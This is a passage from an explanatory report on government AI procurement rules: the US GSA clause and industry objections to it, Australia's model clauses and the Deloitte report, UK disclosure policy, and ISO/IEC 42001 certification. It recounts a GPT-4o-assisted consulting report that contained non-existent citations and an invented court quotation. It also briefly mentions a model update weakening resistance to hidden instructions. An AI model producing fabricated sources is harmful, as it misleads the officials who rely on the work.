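| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Nobody | There is no subcontractor to receive them |

In the last case, the developer published a file and never sees the agency's data, so it does not appear to meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor. The invented company is still bound by the rules and must answer to the agency for the origin of its model, because the exception covers only what a contractor must pass down to subcontractors. The list of components the company keeps for its hosted model would supply most of the information it needs.

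Some models don't clearly fit either definition. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but keeps the data secret, the model is not fully open, yet GSA defines an open-weight model as one whose code and data are both unavailable. The clause also exempts open-source components available as source code, and a supplier might argue that this exemption covers such a model. The supplier would be wise to get the contracting officer's view in writing.

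### The objection that integrators do not control the model

Contractors objected mainly that the June draft held them responsible for other companies' models. The Coalition argued that an integrator cannot guarantee a model's neutrality, stop its developer's staff from reading data, or force the developer to reveal how the model reached an answer. An integrator also cannot make a large developer sign a flow-down clause, because the biggest suppliers sell on standard terms and don't write attestations for individual customers.

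Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to governments, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rules for models it does not control. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the proposal and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected that a publisher that never receives government data could not meet duties designed to protect that data, and that the rule would therefore exclude open models from government contracts. The trade group PSC (2026) also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

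Palantir wanted less responsibility for platform companies and Nvidia wanted less for model publishers, and each had a commercial interest in its position. If GSA had agreed with both without assigning the duties to anyone else, nobody would have been responsible for a faulty model in a government product.

GSA met some of these complaints more fully than others:

| Complaint | June draft | Final text |
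|---|---|---|
| No model is always truthful | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy |
| Contractors would have to report trivial slips | Any known breach within 72 hours | Material violations within 72 hours |
| Open publishers cannot accept the duties | Flow-down to every developer | Flow-down only to companies that handle government data |
| Contractors cannot estimate their liability | The contracting officer fills in a cap on the cost of removing the system | A cap of 25% of the affected order |
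| The clause overrides suppliers' standard terms | It takes precedence | It still takes precedence |

The first change matters most to an integrator. Every language model makes factual errors, so the June wording would have put almost any contractor in breach. Under the final wording, a contractor can defend itself by showing how it tested the agent and what it did about the errors it found.

The change to supplier vetting is more ambiguous. The June draft required "due diligence", and the final text requires "best efforts". The Coalition had asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" wherever a contractor depends on a model supplier. American courts disagree about whether "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts", so GSA may have raised the standard while reducing the number of suppliers it applies to. The June draft let a contractor satisfy its duty through flow-downs or attestations.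 The final text adds documented due diligence as evidence, which should help a company whose supplier refuses to sign. It is unclear whether that evidence is enough by itself.

The last row of the table leaves a problem, because the clause can override a supplier's standard terms in the contract between the agency and the invented company but cannot change what the supplier agreed to. If the developer's terms allow it to keep prompts for 30 days and the company has promised the agency immediate deletion, the company will break that promise as soon as the agent starts work. It could move the agent to its hosted model, find another developer or ask the agency for an exception. The Coalition proposed that GSA negotiate terms with the large developers itself and publish a list of those that accept. GSA has far more bargaining power than a company with 900 staff, though such a list might favour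 developers that are already large.

The objection is more convincing for some duties than for others. Only the developer knows what went into the training data or which of its employees can read prompts, and a contractor should not have to guarantee either. But the invented company chooses and configures the model, and can replace it. The Coalition itself accepted that contractors can document their prompts, check their document search and sample their outputs. An integrator can therefore reasonably promise to test its product and report any decline, even if it cannot explain why the model changed.

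The cap on costs may be less valuable than it looks. On a $4 million order, the company would owe at most $1 million for removing the agent after a termination for cause. But it would also lose the rest of the order, and federal agencies record such terminations in a database that other agencies check before awarding contracts.

### Australia and the Deloitte report

The final GSA clause does not normally apply when a contractor uses AI only for its own internal work. Such use can go wrong, as it did in Australia in 2025, when the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000 (US$290,000). The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that do not exist and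 contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the department's own cloud account. The department said the findings and recommendations stood.

Rules that protect government data would not have prevented these errors, since the data may have been secure throughout. Someone needed to check the references before the department paid. The department also had less reason to look for invented sources while nothing in the report indicated that the authors had used AI.

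Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government bodies on technology, publishes one set of model clauses for suppliers that use AI in their own work and another for suppliers that build or sell AI systems. With the first set, a department can require a supplier to ask permission before using AI, keep records of that use and remain responsible for the result. The clauses are templates, so they bind a supplier only if the department puts them into the contract. Approving the use of AI also doesn't ensure that a report is accurate, because the department could still receive invented references and fail to check them.

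Australia's approach suits consulting work better than GSA's does. If the invented company used its rented model to write a security review for the federal agency, GSA's clause would normally not cover the model, as long as the company didn't deliver it to the agency or give the agency access to it. If the agency noticed a fault in the review, it could still reject the review under ordinary contract law.

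### Questions for suppliers in the United Kingdom

The British government relies more on disclosure than on fixed requirements. A procurement policy note, PPN 017, gives central government departments sample questions for bidders. Departments can ask whether a company used AI to write its bid and whether its service will include AI. The answer about the bid does not affect the score.

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, including those that significantly influence decisions about the public. A record describes what the tool does, who supplied it and how it works. The department may need the integrator to provide the technical details, so it should require them in the contract.

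The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, which it treated as slow progress. The low count could partly mean that departments used few tools that qualified. If a government does not consistently meet its own disclosure rule, suppliers have less reason to expect close checks on their own compliance.

### Certificates and evidence of compliance

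Some buyers ask for a certificate instead of writing their own safety terms. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and deals with suppliers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows the standard.

The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not certify any particular product. A company could follow good procedures and still sell an agent that misses a third of security flaws. The certificate may also cover only one department, so a buyer should read its scope. For the invented company, the most useful part might be the supplier records it has to keep, which could also serve as evidence of its best efforts under the GSA clause.

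There is little evidence that government buyers require ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In its March draft, GSA asked for documentation consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and did not mention ISO/IEC 42001. The Coalition's examples of certificates it wanted GSA to accept from model suppliers were SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which both concern information security. Some private buyers have gone further. Microsoft, for example, includes ISO/IEC 42001 in its requirements for some suppliers of AI systems. Many claims of growing demand come from firms that sell certification or advice on obtaining it.

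It is also too early to know whether contractors comply with the GSA clause. By early December it had been in effect for less than seven weeks. GSA had scheduled it to be added on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of standing contracts from which agencies buy commercial products. The number of 72-hour notices, seven-day notices and suspensions in the first year would be better evidence of compliance than contractors' policies. GSA could publish those totals without naming any company.

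### Customers outside the contract

Even full compliance would protect only the customers whose contracts contain these terms. An integrator that does not sell to the government can ignore the terms, and some technology companies warned GSA that they might pursue government work through other channels.

The invented company runs 46 AI systems, and the clause covers only the security agent it sells to the federal agency. Suppose three of its other agents, including the bank's refund agent and the hospital's booking agent, use the same rented model. If the company finds while testing the security agent that an update has weakened the model's resistance to hidden instructions, it must tell the federal agency within seven days. The clause does not require it to tell the bank or the hospital, though their own contracts might.
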